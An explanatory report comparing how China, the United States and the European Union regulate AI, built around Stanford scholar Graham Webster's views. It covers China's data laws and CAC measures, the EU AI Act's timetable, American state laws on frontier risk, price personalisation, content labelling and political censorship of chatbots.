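# Graham Webster on how China, the United States and the European Union regulate AI

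## Who Graham Webster is and what is being compared

Graham Webster is a research scholar at Stanford University who studies Chinese technology policy and US-China relations. He edits the DigiChina Project, which translates Chinese technology laws and policy documents and explains them to English-speaking readers. Since 2023, he has compared China's regulation of artificial intelligence with that of the United States, and occasionally that of the European Union, in interviews, short essays and press comments.

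Webster argues that China already has a working and fairly coherent set of rules for the AI that people use today. Some protect public safety and consumers, while others serve political censorship. They contain little on frontier risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable AI models, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. Most of this argument comes from one long conversation, which Hendrix (2025) published as *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan*. Webster described himself there as "quite agnostic" about existential risk from AI, so his remark about frontier risk is mainly a description of Chinese rules and only partly a complaint.

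### Webster's work and DigiChina

Webster started as a journalist in Beijing, writing about the Chinese internet for CNET News. From 2012 to 2017 he ran Yale Law School's "Track II" dialogues, in which American and Chinese experts and former officials work on disputes between their countries. He then cofounded DigiChina at the think tank New America and brought it to Stanford in 2019, according to his biography at CISAC, the Stanford security centre where he works.

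DigiChina began as an informal group of people who could read Chinese legal and bureaucratic language and wanted to explain it to others. In the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster*, he recalled hearing people in Washington insist that Chinese technology policy is all secret. He said the political system is often opaque, but anyone who reads Chinese can find a great deal in public documents. The project therefore starts from the text of a law or draft, publishes a translation, and often asks lawyers and scholars to comment on it. In 2025 Webster told Hendrix that translation had become a little less important and that the project now also wrote longer reports on subjects such as cross-border data flows.

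This way of working is good at establishing what companies must do on paper. It is a less direct guide to what officials enforce.

### Where Webster has made the comparison

No single book or paper sets out Webster's view. The 2025 interview and a June 2026 essay contain full arguments. The other items are short introductions, press quotations, or pieces on neighbouring subjects:

- April 2023: Webster signed a two-paragraph introduction to DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a forum on China's draft rules for generative AI. He described the draft and compared no countries.
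- August 2023: Webster introduced a second forum, DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*. The introduction contains an early judgement on pace, that the Chinese government had acted "relatively quickly" on generative AI.
- August 3, 2025: Justin Hendrix, who edits the nonprofit outlet Tech Policy Press, published the interview. Webster had just spent nine days in China and attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Much of the talk concerns the AI action plans that Washington and Beijing had released in late July, but Webster also described China's domestic rules at length.
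- February 2026: the *New York Times* quoted Webster twice in an article that also ran as The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026). One quotation concerns the Chinese state's wish to guide how AI transforms society, the other its worry that enforcement could hurt business. Neither mentions another country.
- June 12, 2026: Webster contributed a short essay to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, an exchange among several specialists. It is the most direct comparison of China and the United States that he has written, and it leaves the EU out.
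- "Here It Comes", Webster's newsletter: the issues that bear on AI deal mostly with rivalry between the two countries. One asks what Anthropic meant by alleging that Chinese labs had used its services to improve their own models. Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 73* (2026) summarised another piece of Webster's Substack writing, which argues that talk of an "AI race" makes little sense without an agreed finish line. In a line that Webster later quoted on the social network Bluesky, the newsletter also warns against assuming that American AI is "democratic".

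There is very little from Webster on Europe. In the 2025 interview he contrasted China with the EU's AI Act, "with all its complexity and kind of uncertainty" about how it would work in practice. In China, he said, a company knows that it may not use customers' personal data to charge some of them more. This comparison is about legal certainty, not whether European rules are stricter than Chinese ones or slower to arrive. Webster also joined a March 2022 ChinaFile discussion about European and Chinese strategies for setting technology standards, but that is a different subject from binding rules on AI, and the AI Act was still a draft.

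Contributors to the DigiChina forums did compare China with the EU, some in detail. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment contrasted China's separate rules with the EU's single act. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, who led the translation of the proposed Chinese AI law, saw some resemblance between it and the EU's approach. Webster invited and introduced these comments, but the views are the contributors' own.

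### China: three laws and the rules built on them

Webster traces Chinese AI regulation to what he calls the "three laws". They aren't mainly about AI, but the duties they create for anyone who runs a network or handles data also cover recommendation algorithms and chatbots.

The Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in 2017, applies to "network operators", a term broad enough to cover almost any company with a website or an app. Operators must secure their systems, keep network logs, check the identity of users of many services and stop the spread of illegal content. Those that run critical infrastructure must also store personal information and important data inside China. An amendment in force since January 2026 added an article on AI that states policy more than it sets duties for companies. It promises state support for research, along with better ethics rules and risk monitoring.

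The Data Security Law followed in September 2021 and covers all data, personal or not. It sets up a system for grading data by the harm a leak or misuse could do to the country or the public. Companies that handle "important data" must name someone responsible for it and assess the risks regularly. Any company needs official approval before giving data stored in China to a foreign court or police force.

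The Personal Information Protection Law came into force on November 1, 2021. Companies must assess the impact of risky processing, answer people's requests about their own information and follow set procedures before sending it abroad. Bloomberg Law's *Consumer Data Privacy* notes that many of the law's concepts come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The law also contains the ban on unreasonable price differences that Webster often cites. But Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, wrote in the August 2023 DigiChina forum that, to his knowledge, nobody had yet enforced its provisions on harmful automated decisions. When Webster called such pricing "simply illegal" two years later, he was describing the law's text.

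On top of the three laws sit the rules that deal with AI by name. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issues most of them, sometimes jointly with other agencies. They are targeted rules, each for one kind of AI use:

- Provisions on recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in an app, have applied since 2022. They created a filing system through which companies give regulators details of their algorithms.
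- Rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for synthetic media such as deepfakes, have applied since January 2023.
- The Interim Measures, in force since August 15, 2023, cover generative AI services offered to the public.
- Later rules require conspicuous labels on AI-generated content.
- In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued measures on human-like AI companions, which the University of Cologne describes as the first dedicated regulation of its kind in the world.

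These are all administrative measures, not statutes. China's legislature, the National People's Congress, or its Standing Committee passes statutes. Regulators such as the CAC, whose job is to put the statutes into effect, issue administrative measures. These measures also bind companies, but a regulator can write, revise or replace them without a vote in the legislature.

That freedom comes with a weaker legal footing. A Chinese regulator's measure may not impose new duties on citizens or companies without some basis in a higher law, and it can set only modest penalties. The Interim Measures therefore open by listing the three laws among their sources, and they refer violations to those laws for punishment. Webster, who has translated such texts for years, told Hendrix that a law opens with the principle it implements and a regulation with the law it implements.

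Reports about "China's AI law" often lose this distinction. In June 2023, two sets of CAC rules on algorithms were already in force, but *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023), an article in the state-run Global Times, reported that a planned AI law would be the country's first national legislation on AI, because it counted only statutes. The legislature has not passed that law. Academics have written proposed texts, called scholars' drafts, which have no legal force and which the legislature may use or ignore. Another contributor to the June 2026 ChinaFile exchange compared three of these drafts, from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the China University of Political Science and Law, and Nanjing University.

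Webster described China's rules as "not totally comprehensive" but "quite coherent". He stressed that the important rules are national, with some local experiments in zones for self-driving cars or cross-border data. Others who study the same texts see more disorder among the agencies. Mingli Shi, another contributor to DigiChina's August 2023 forum, wrote that the CAC is supposed to coordinate privacy regulation but shares the field with the market regulator, the industry ministry, the police ministry and others. Shi cited a Chinese saying about nine dragons governing the water. The two views are compatible, since the texts can fit together while the agencies that apply them compete, but Webster's praise suits the texts better than the agencies.

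### The European Union: one act, with a moving timetable

The EU, by contrast, passed a comprehensive law, meant to cover most uses of AI. Its official name, Regulation 2024/1689, can mislead readers used to American or Chinese terms, because an EU "regulation" is legislation. The European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it, and it applies directly in every member state. It therefore ranks with China's three laws rather than the CAC's measures.

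The AI Act sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. Sajduk and Dziwisz (2024), in *Comparative Analysis of AI Development Strategies*, count four levels:

| Level | Examples | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring; manipulation that causes serious harm | A ban |
| High risk | AI for hiring, credit scoring or policing | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and other checks |
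| Limited risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI or AI-made content |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters, most video games | No special duties |

A separate chapter deals with general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots, and adds duties for the most powerful of them.

The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its bans took effect in February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models followed that August. The high-risk duties, which make up most of the Act, were due in August 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the EU has since postponed them by 16 months, so they are now due in December 2027. The transparency rules took effect on August 2, 2026. Webster's remark about uncertainty has held up well, because a year after he made it, companies in Europe were still waiting for the postponed high-risk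 duties to apply.

### The United States: existing law and the states

The United States has no general federal law on AI or on privacy. Webster considers the lack of a privacy law very important because data law is the foundation of the Chinese system. He told Hendrix that Americans instead have "a kind of patchwork state by state". In the 2026 ChinaFile essay, he described federal policy as the "light and uneven discipline" of existing laws. Agencies and courts apply older rules on consumer protection, discrimination or liability when an AI product does harm, and most of the newer federal steps are voluntary.

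The federal government does act on AI through the president. The action plan of July 2025 called for faster building and fewer rules. A later executive order provided for 30 days of voluntary government oversight before a model's release. Another ChinaFile contributor linked the order to alarm over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Executive orders and Chinese measures are both weaker than statutes, but for different reasons. An executive order mainly directs federal agencies. It cannot create broad new duties for companies unless Congress has already given the president that power, and the next president can cancel it.

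That leaves the states to legislate. California has a general privacy law and an AI law that requires companies to plan for catastrophic risks, and other states have passed their own laws. Congress has argued over whether to let them continue. In 2025 some Republicans tried to use a budget bill to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal.

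China and the EU resemble each other on privacy, and the United States differs from both. Of the three, only the EU has passed a comprehensive AI law. Webster's contrast between a "built out" China and a patchwork America depends on counting the CAC's measures and the data laws beneath them. If only comprehensive AI statutes counted, the two countries would look the same at the national level.

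## Whether China regulates faster, and why its rules come in pieces

In May 2023, while the CAC was still taking comments on its draft rules for generative AI, Axios' *China races ahead of U.S. on AI regulation* (2023) reported that Beijing was "way ahead of Washington" in enacting rules for the technology. Webster's claim was narrower, since his phrase "relatively quickly", from August 2023, referred only to those generative AI rules. When he told Hendrix two years later that the Chinese system was "much more built out" than the American one, he was describing how much regulation existed, not how quickly it was written.

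"Faster" can mean being the first to have a binding rule on some use of AI, taking the least time to turn a draft into a rule in force, or being the quickest to change a rule that works badly. China has often been first. Its regulators turn their drafts into rules in force very quickly, but its record is much more mixed when the legislature has to act. There is good evidence that China revises drafts quickly, but little evidence that it does the same with rules already in force.

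### Who had a binding rule first

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI were all in effect before the EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the United States still has no federal equivalent. Early rules also helped with later ones. Axios credited the deepfake rules with giving Chinese regulators a head start on ChatGPT, although nobody had written them with such a chatbot in mind.

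This lead is limited to rules written specifically for AI. The EU has had common privacy rules since 1995, and since 2018 the GDPR has restricted fully automated decisions about people. China had no general privacy law until 2021.

American states were also ahead on AI companions, the chatbots that play a friend or partner. California's governor signed a law on them in October 2025, more than two months before the CAC published its draft. Roeingh (2026), in *Love, Simulated*, calls the Chinese rules the first of their kind "at national level", which is consistent with California's earlier state law. China may have borrowed from California. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, note that both require a reminder to take a break, after three hours of use in California and two in China. They add that Chinese policy specialists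 follow American regulation closely and often adapt what they find useful.

### Four months for the generative AI rules

The Interim Measures are the best evidence that China regulates quickly. The CAC published a draft on April 11, 2023 and took comments until May 10. The draft made companies responsible for the legality of all their training data and required them to ensure its "veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". Output had to be truthful and reflect "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of social and political ideals. If a model produced banned content, the company had three months to retrain it not to do so again.

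The main objection was that developers train these models on huge amounts of text from the internet, and nobody can vouch for all of it. Early Chinese models also built on foreign ones such as Meta's Llama, whose training data included material that China censors, from sites like Reddit and Wikipedia. According to the *New York Times* article that quoted Webster in February 2026, the draft rule would have set Chinese companies back by months. Alice Zhu, a lawyer who has represented Alibaba, told the newspaper that some influential technology companies had successfully lobbied to change draft policies.

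The final text came out in July and was much milder. As ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* points out, companies no longer had to ensure that training data were true and accurate. They only had to "employ effective measures" to make them more so. The controls on output now applied only to services open to the general public, so a laboratory could build and test a model without being subject to them. The final text also dropped the three-month deadline for retraining, but it kept the demand that public chatbots respect core socialist values.

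The Interim Measures took effect on August 15, 126 days after the draft, but companies did not yet know how regulators would test for compliance. Singer and Sheehan explain that TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published a document on this several months later. It set out how to check training data and a model's answers for illegal content. China therefore took about four months to make the rules binding, but longer to give companies a workable test.

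### Why measures and statutes are hard to compare

Set beside the AI Act, four months looks astonishing. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force more than three years later. Its postponed high-risk duties will arrive over six and a half years after the proposal. Other rules give a better sense of how much depends on who writes them:

| Rule | Written by | First official draft | Entry into force | Time taken |
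|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: Interim Measures | Regulators | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months |
| China: AI companion measures | Regulators | December 2025 | July 2026 | 6½ months |
| California: AI companion law | State legislature | January 2025 | January 2026 | 11 months |
| China: Personal Information Protection Law | National legislature | October 2020 | November 2021 | 1 year |
| EU: AI Act | Parliament and member states | April 2021 | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
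| EU: GDPR | Parliament and member states | January 2012 | May 2016 | 4 years 4 months |

The CAC and six other agencies could issue the Interim Measures on their own authority, while the AI Act needed a majority in the European Parliament and the agreement of most of the EU's 27 governments. The AI Act also created new duties across the whole economy, whereas the Interim Measures rely on three laws that the Chinese legislature had already passed. The four-month figure doesn't include the years spent on those laws.

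The two privacy laws are a fairer comparison because both are general statutes. China was still much faster, taking one year against more than four. But that count starts with the official draft, and Webster describes an earlier one in his introduction to DigiChina's August 2023 forum. In the early 2000s, a government office asked a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, including the scholar Zhou Hanhua, to work on a personal information law. The team produced a draft in 2005, but the effort then stalled for years. By the time officials took it up again in the late 2010s, technology and law had changed so much that hardly any of the old draft survives in the law that took effect in 2021. Counting from the 2005 draft, China's law took 16 years.

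Webster told this story as a warning about the AI Law the government had just announced. A Chinese statute can pass quickly once the leadership wants it, but it can be delayed for a very long time before that, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is about to advance or has stalled.

### How quickly the rules change

China's regulators rewrote the draft generative AI rules in about three months and also revised the supporting technical standard before it was final. ChinAI notes that an early version of the standard required a blacklist of data sources, which later drafts dropped.

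Chinese regulators have tended to add new rules rather than amend those already in force. The deepfake rules took effect in January 2023, the generative AI rules seven months later, and detailed rules on labelling AI-generated content on September 1, 2025. This lets regulators respond quickly, but it also increases the number of rules. Amending a statute is slower. The Cybersecurity Law had been in force for over eight years when its article on AI took effect.

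The EU can also change course, as it did when it amended the AI Act to postpone the duties for high-risk systems before companies had to comply. A comprehensive law is harder to correct than a regulator's measure, but the difference is smaller than the original timetables suggest.

### The AI Law that has not arrived

The State Council, China's cabinet, announced in mid-2023 that it would work towards an AI Law. That August, another team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a scholars' draft. Its main tool was a "negative list" of risky kinds of AI that companies would need a government permit to develop or release. The draft also proposed a national AI office to oversee the field.

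Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, writing in the DigiChina forum, called the approach flexible and pragmatic, and said its success would depend on what regulators put on the list, which the draft left open. The draft also addressed frontier risk. A mostly external body would report each year on developers of foundation models, the large models that others adapt for many purposes. Other articles in the draft called for human control over AI, even when it operates autonomously.

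The official law seemed close for a while, but China had not passed one by the end of 2025. Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), a notice from an American law firm, reported that the State Council planned to send a draft to the legislature that year. On April 16, 2024, legal institutes and universities published a second version of the scholars' draft. It still required permits for activities on the negative list but required only registration for the rest, to spare companies unnecessary work.

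In 2026, officials kept promising progress:

- In March, the head of the legislature's Standing Committee said that it would step up research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026).
- In May, the State Council promised in the preface to its yearly plan to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" on AI. The plan, which China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) translates, names 14 bills for submission during the year and 28 more in preparation. None is an AI Law.
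- On July 31, a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said that the government would speed up the AI Law, as TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* reported.
- On November 3, another official of the same agency, Wang Ruomeng, promised faster work on "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reported the remarks, noted that China still had no national law devoted to AI.

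Three days later, the Standing Committee passed laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctic activities. It also ratified the agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported, but it did not pass an AI Law. China has been working on one for about three and a half years, slightly longer than the EU took to bring the AI Act from proposal into force.

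Wang also promised further legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, so if an AI Law comes, it will probably sit above the targeted rules rather than replace them. Cities and provinces are also writing their own rules. Liaowang's *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in a state-run news magazine, presents this local legislation as a way to explore what later rules on AI safety should contain. Webster gave local experiments a smaller role in 2025, when he stressed that the rules were mostly national.

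### The case for targeted rules, and the case against

*Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance*, by O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan (2023), is the best-known account of China's approach. They describe one law for most uses of AI as "horizontal" and separate rules for different uses as "vertical". In their view, the EU leans horizontal and China leans vertical, but each uses elements of the other approach. The AI Act sets broad requirements and leaves the details to standards bodies, regulators and courts. China writes separate rules but reuses the same regulatory tools across them.

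O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan's main example of a shared tool is the algorithm registry, the filing system that China created for recommendation algorithms and used again in its deepfake rules. They expected that later rules might also use it, and the 2026 measures on AI companions do direct companies to the same registry.

A targeted rule can also fit its subject closely. China's rules on recommendation algorithms forbid apps from setting excessive workloads for delivery drivers, and its deepfake rules require a person's consent before anyone manipulates their face or voice. Neither requirement would make sense for the other technology. Regulators can also learn from each rule before they write the next. Sheehan told Axios that AI regulation is "highly iterative" and that no government is likely to get it completely right on the first try.

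Xue Lan, dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University, goes further. He chairs a national expert committee on AI governance and helped to develop the idea of "agile governance", which he explained to Kuo in a 2026 podcast (*Agile Governance*). Regulators normally try to study a problem thoroughly, leave no gaps and consult everyone concerned. With AI, Xue argued, the technology has changed by the time they finish. He said they should therefore move fast, accept that a rule will be incomplete and partly wrong, and stop treating companies as enemies.

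This is a good argument for writing rules early, but it depends on regulators returning to fix their mistakes. It is also an insider's account of how the system is supposed to work. There are simpler reasons why the rules come in pieces. The CAC can issue a measure without waiting for the legislature, and the government worries about slowing the industry down. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told the *New York Times* that China does not want strict rules, "especially hard law", to harm companies' incentives to innovate. That would help explain why China keeps issuing targeted rules but has not passed the AI Law.

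O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan warn that the targeted approach could produce a patchwork of rules that is badly thought out as a whole and expensive to follow. Each agency may invent its own tools, and new uses of AI may fall between existing rules. Some Chinese requirements are so vague that they mainly give regulators the power to demand whatever changes they want. When the AI company Zhipu prepared to sell shares in Hong Kong, it warned investors about the burden of complying with half a dozen or more AI-related regulations and said it could not be sure regulators would always find it compliant.

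O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan don't say whether comprehensive or targeted regulation is better. A comprehensive law gives companies more predictability, but only works if the legislature can keep it up to date. Targeted rules need agencies that coordinate well. They also suggest that China's separate rules could become building blocks for a broader law, as earlier internet rules did for the Cybersecurity Law.

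### The latest test: AI companions

The rules on AI companions test both sides of this argument. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology regulation, the public consultation ran from December 27, 2025 to January 25, 2026. The final measures came out on April 10 and took effect on July 15.

The draft covered services that simulate a human personality and "engage in emotional interaction". Singer and Sheehan thought this could include nearly every public chatbot. The most burdensome provision concerned training data. The existing standard let a company train its models on users' conversations unless they opted out, provided the setting was no more than four clicks away. The draft required each user's separate consent. Chen He, a data compliance manager whose commentary ChinAI translated, expected AI companies to object collectively. Singer and Sheehan called the provision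 a "prime candidate" for softening.

The final text did soften it. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) compares the two versions and translates the final one:

| Subject | Draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction with a human-like AI | Only *continuous* emotional interaction; customer service, work assistants and similar tools excluded |
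| Training on users' conversations | Separate consent for all of them | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Talk of suicide or self-harm | A human must take over the conversation | The company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Elderly users | No imitation of their relatives | Ban dropped |
| Minors | Emotional companions allowed with a guardian's permission | No virtual partners or relatives at all |

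The comparison cannot prove that companies caused these changes. The evidence that they did is strongest for the consent rule, because people who knew the industry had predicted both the objection and the outcome. The human takeover had critics outside the industry. Singer and Sheehan cite the legal scholar Jeremy Daum, who worried that a stranger suddenly joining a private conversation could make matters worse.

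The regulators also tightened the rules in places, banning virtual partners for minors outright and adding fines. ChinAI's author, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, had expected them to weaken the requirement that training data comply with core socialist values. They kept it, even though companies had won relief on training data in 2023.

So the drafting process corrected some real problems within a few months, as supporters of targeted rules would hope. But Roeingh notes that the key phrase, which his article translates as "sustained emotional interaction", remains vague, and that companies have had to decide for themselves what separates a companion from an ordinary assistant. Several large companies responded cautiously. Tencent's Yuanbao closed its companion service on June 30, and Alibaba's Qianwen did so on July 15. ByteDance's Doubao, with about 345 million monthly users, gave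 people three months to move their data to a sister app.

The measures also overlap with other new rules. Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm, describes separate measures from March 2026 that require expert review of certain high-risk AI activities affecting people's behaviour, emotions or health. In April, regulators opened a consultation on draft rules for "digital virtual humans" (computer-generated characters). Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services* (2026) reports that the draft contains its own duties to prevent addiction. If the draft is adopted unchanged, a companion app with an animated face might have to comply with all three sets of rules.

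The EU has begun to add a targeted rule for AI companions even though it already has a comprehensive law, the AI Act. Roeingh finds that the Act fits companions poorly. It bans manipulation that causes or is likely to cause significant harm, but emotional dependence builds up slowly and is hard to trace to any one decision. Its requirement to tell users that they are talking to a machine does little for people who already know. On September 17, 2026, the European Commission therefore proposed the EU KIDS Act, which includes specific rules for companions and chatbots that minors can use.

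## Whether China regulates more strictly, and the place of information control

Webster told Hendrix that China's AI rules were "much more built out" than America's, but he did not say that they were stricter. A country can have many lenient rules or a few severe ones. Which system is strictest depends on the subject. China is strictest on personalised prices and on labels for AI-generated content, though the EU is close behind on labels. China is also far stricter than the EU or the United States on political content. The EU and several American states now require more than China does on frontier risk.

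### Personalised prices

As an example of consumer protection, Webster described an online shop that knows he likes photography. It might guess that he would overpay for a photography book and raise the price for him alone. He told Hendrix that he had seen reports of American companies trying this, and that in China it is "simply illegal".

China's Personal Information Protection Law forbids companies that use automated decisions only from imposing "unreasonable" differences in price or other terms of sale. It doesn't define "unreasonable", so it may allow a discount for new customers but forbid a surcharge for loyal ones. Chinese consumers call the surcharge "using big data to kill the familiar", because regular customers often pay the most. The rules on recommendation algorithms also forbid unreasonable price differences based on people's preferences or buying habits. Since July 2024, consumer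 protection regulations have also forbidden sellers from secretly charging people different prices for the same product on the same terms.

The EU regulates personalised pricing mainly through disclosure. Since May 2022, sellers have had to tell consumers when an automated system has personalised a price, but they may still personalise prices within the limits of privacy and discrimination law. The United States has no federal rule specifically on personalised pricing. New York has required a notice since November 2025, so a shop there can charge one customer more than another if it tells the customer that an algorithm set the price using their data.

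China has the strictest rule on paper. Its effect is harder to judge, because when Hunter Dorwart looked at the law's provisions on automated decisions in 2023, he knew of no enforcement.

### Labels on AI-generated content

The CAC runs a yearly enforcement campaign called Qinglang, or "Clean and Bright", against various kinds of online content. Webster said the 2025 campaign was checking whether influencers and others who publish their own material had labelled what they made with AI. He stressed that the requirement was simple, since a conspicuous notice was enough and the file didn't need a hidden encrypted mark.

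The labelling measures that took effect a month later require more. Ge Chen of Durham Law School describes them in the China chapter of a report on AI and free speech led by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025). AI services must put a visible or audible label on text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, and a second label in the file's metadata, the information stored with a file that viewers don't normally see.

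Platforms such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, must check this metadata when someone uploads a file. If it contains the hidden label, the platform must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If the label is missing but the uploader declares the use of AI, or the platform detects signs of it, the platform must still add a notice that the content may be, or is suspected to be, AI-generated. Chen thinks these rules could burden anonymous and artistic work.

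The EU's transparency rules have similar core requirements. Companies that make generative AI must mark its output in a form that other software can detect, and anyone who publishes a deepfake professionally must disclose it. But the AI Act exempts people who post for private purposes from this disclosure duty, and it lets artists and satirists use a discreet notice. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lists labelling deepfakes as one way the very largest platforms can reduce risks. China's rules also cover ordinary users and smaller platforms.

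The United States has no general federal labelling rule. California's AI Transparency Act comes closest. It requires large AI providers to embed hidden information about the origin of images, video and audio, and to offer users a visible label, but it doesn't cover text. Duties for large platforms follow in January 2027.

### Political content

Webster said that China's detailed rules on deepfakes and generative AI are meant to protect "the integrity of the information space from the Chinese state's perspective". In his view, this means protecting public safety and private legal interests that people elsewhere would recognise as legitimate, but also political censorship, which stops people from fomenting rebellion, discussing the 1989 crackdown on the Tiananmen protests or calling Xi Jinping an idiot.

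The same provisions often serve both purposes. Article 4 of the Interim Measures bans content that incites people to subvert the state or break up the country, as well as violent and obscene content. It also requires companies to prevent discrimination and respect other people's privacy and reputation. Laws on reputation can protect people shown in humiliating deepfakes, but they can also be used politically. Chen reports that Chinese authorities have prosecuted people for defamation because they criticised Mao Zedong, Xi or other leaders. Online defamation can become a crime once a post reaches 5,000 views or 500 shares, which AI-generated satire could easily do.

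Matt Sheehan wrote in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2023) that information control was a central goal of all three of China's early AI rules, though he found many other notable provisions in them. The consumer protection in the rules is therefore not just for show, but the censorship is too central to remove by deleting a clause or two.

The duty to uphold "core socialist values" is the best-known example. The official list has twelve values, including prosperity, democracy, patriotism and friendliness, and nobody could test a chatbot against words like these. The standards committee TC260 turned them into something closer to an exam in early 2024. Its document tells companies to prepare:

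- at least 2,000 questions covering a list of risks, with acceptable answers to at least 90% of those sampled;
- at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse, with a refusal rate of at least 95%;
- at least 500 questions that it should answer, with a refusal rate of no more than 5%.

Some of the questions the chatbot should answer are about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making it refuse to discuss politics, and the chatbot has to give acceptable answers.

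Services that can influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launch. If illegal content appears later, the company must stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model and report it to the authorities. Chen adds that officials interpret terms such as "public order" and "social morality" broadly.

Neither the EU nor the United States requires chatbots to support an official ideology. But Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025), in *China’s AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, criticise the EU for telling companies to reduce "negative effects on society as a whole", because they fear this will lead companies to suppress lawful political speech. In the United States, the First Amendment limits government control of speech much more firmly, and a federal judge used it to strike down a California law against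 political deepfakes.

The DeepSeek app and ByteDance's Doubao app avoid politically sensitive subjects, but Webster wasn't sure that the underlying models were "durably censored". This matters for people outside China because anyone can download an open model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), run the model without the Chinese app and train it further. Webster mentioned that Perplexity, an AI search company based outside China, had tried to remove the censorship from DeepSeek's models this way.

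Later evidence suggests that some of the censorship is in the models' weights. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* cites research by the China Media Project on a Ugandan chatbot, whose developers fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen-3 model for a local language. The chatbot still echoed Beijing's preferred accounts of China, and it softened criticism of Uganda's own government. This is consistent with companies filtering training data as well as answers. It doesn't prove the censorship is permanent, because the developers were teaching the model a language and had no particular reason to remove the censorship.

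### The American demand for "objective" AI

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for AI systems that are objective and free of ideological bias. Webster, who translates Chinese rules, called this "a hell of an echo". Many Chinese laws bar information services from violating the public good or social morality. He said the language is so vague that it amounts to "if we say so your content is illegal". He thought the administration was now doing the same with "objective" truth, while treating any mention of diversity, equity and inclusion as forbidden.

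The wording is similar, but Webster was commenting on the plan and said he had not read the executive orders released with it. The order on "woke AI" is narrower than his comparison implies. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama point out that it covers only the models the federal government buys, and that companies can largely comply by disclosing information such as specifications and test results. An American company that ignores the order may lose a government contract but can still sell its chatbot to everyone else, whereas a Chinese company that fails the content test cannot legally launch a public chatbot. American companies can also go to court, and Webster expected judges to have a say. Chen writes that no Chinese court has ever weighed the constitutional right to free speech against other interests.

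Informal pressure is the better argument for Webster's parallel. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama recall that Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in January 2025. Donald Trump answered "Probably" when a reporter asked whether his threats against Mark Zuckerberg had caused the change.

### Frontier risk

Webster found Chinese regulators "a lot more hands off" about the dangers of future AI. He said the rules did not seriously address the possibility of a model becoming superintelligent and escaping control. Officials were also cautious about restricting models that might help someone make a biological weapon, though China has a general biosecurity law. Several people in China had told him that the most advanced models were American, so they expected any danger to show up there first.

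Webster dismissed stories of an AI taking over the world as "fun sci-fi stuff", but he took biological misuse and cyberattacks seriously. He thought international efforts to contain these risks would fail if the United States didn't restrain its own companies.

Less than two months later, California's governor signed SB 53, and *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026), a New York Magazine article, counts three states with laws on catastrophic risk. The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describe the state laws in this table:

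| Rule | Applies from | Main duties for the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, chapter on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Test the most powerful models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
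| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

These state laws are fairly light. They mostly require a company to explain how it manages catastrophic risks, and let it choose the methods. They may not all survive, since an executive order in late 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The EU goes further, because the European Commission can demand information about a model, order changes and fine the company. Still, the description of the United States as leaving its AI companies unregulated is out of date.

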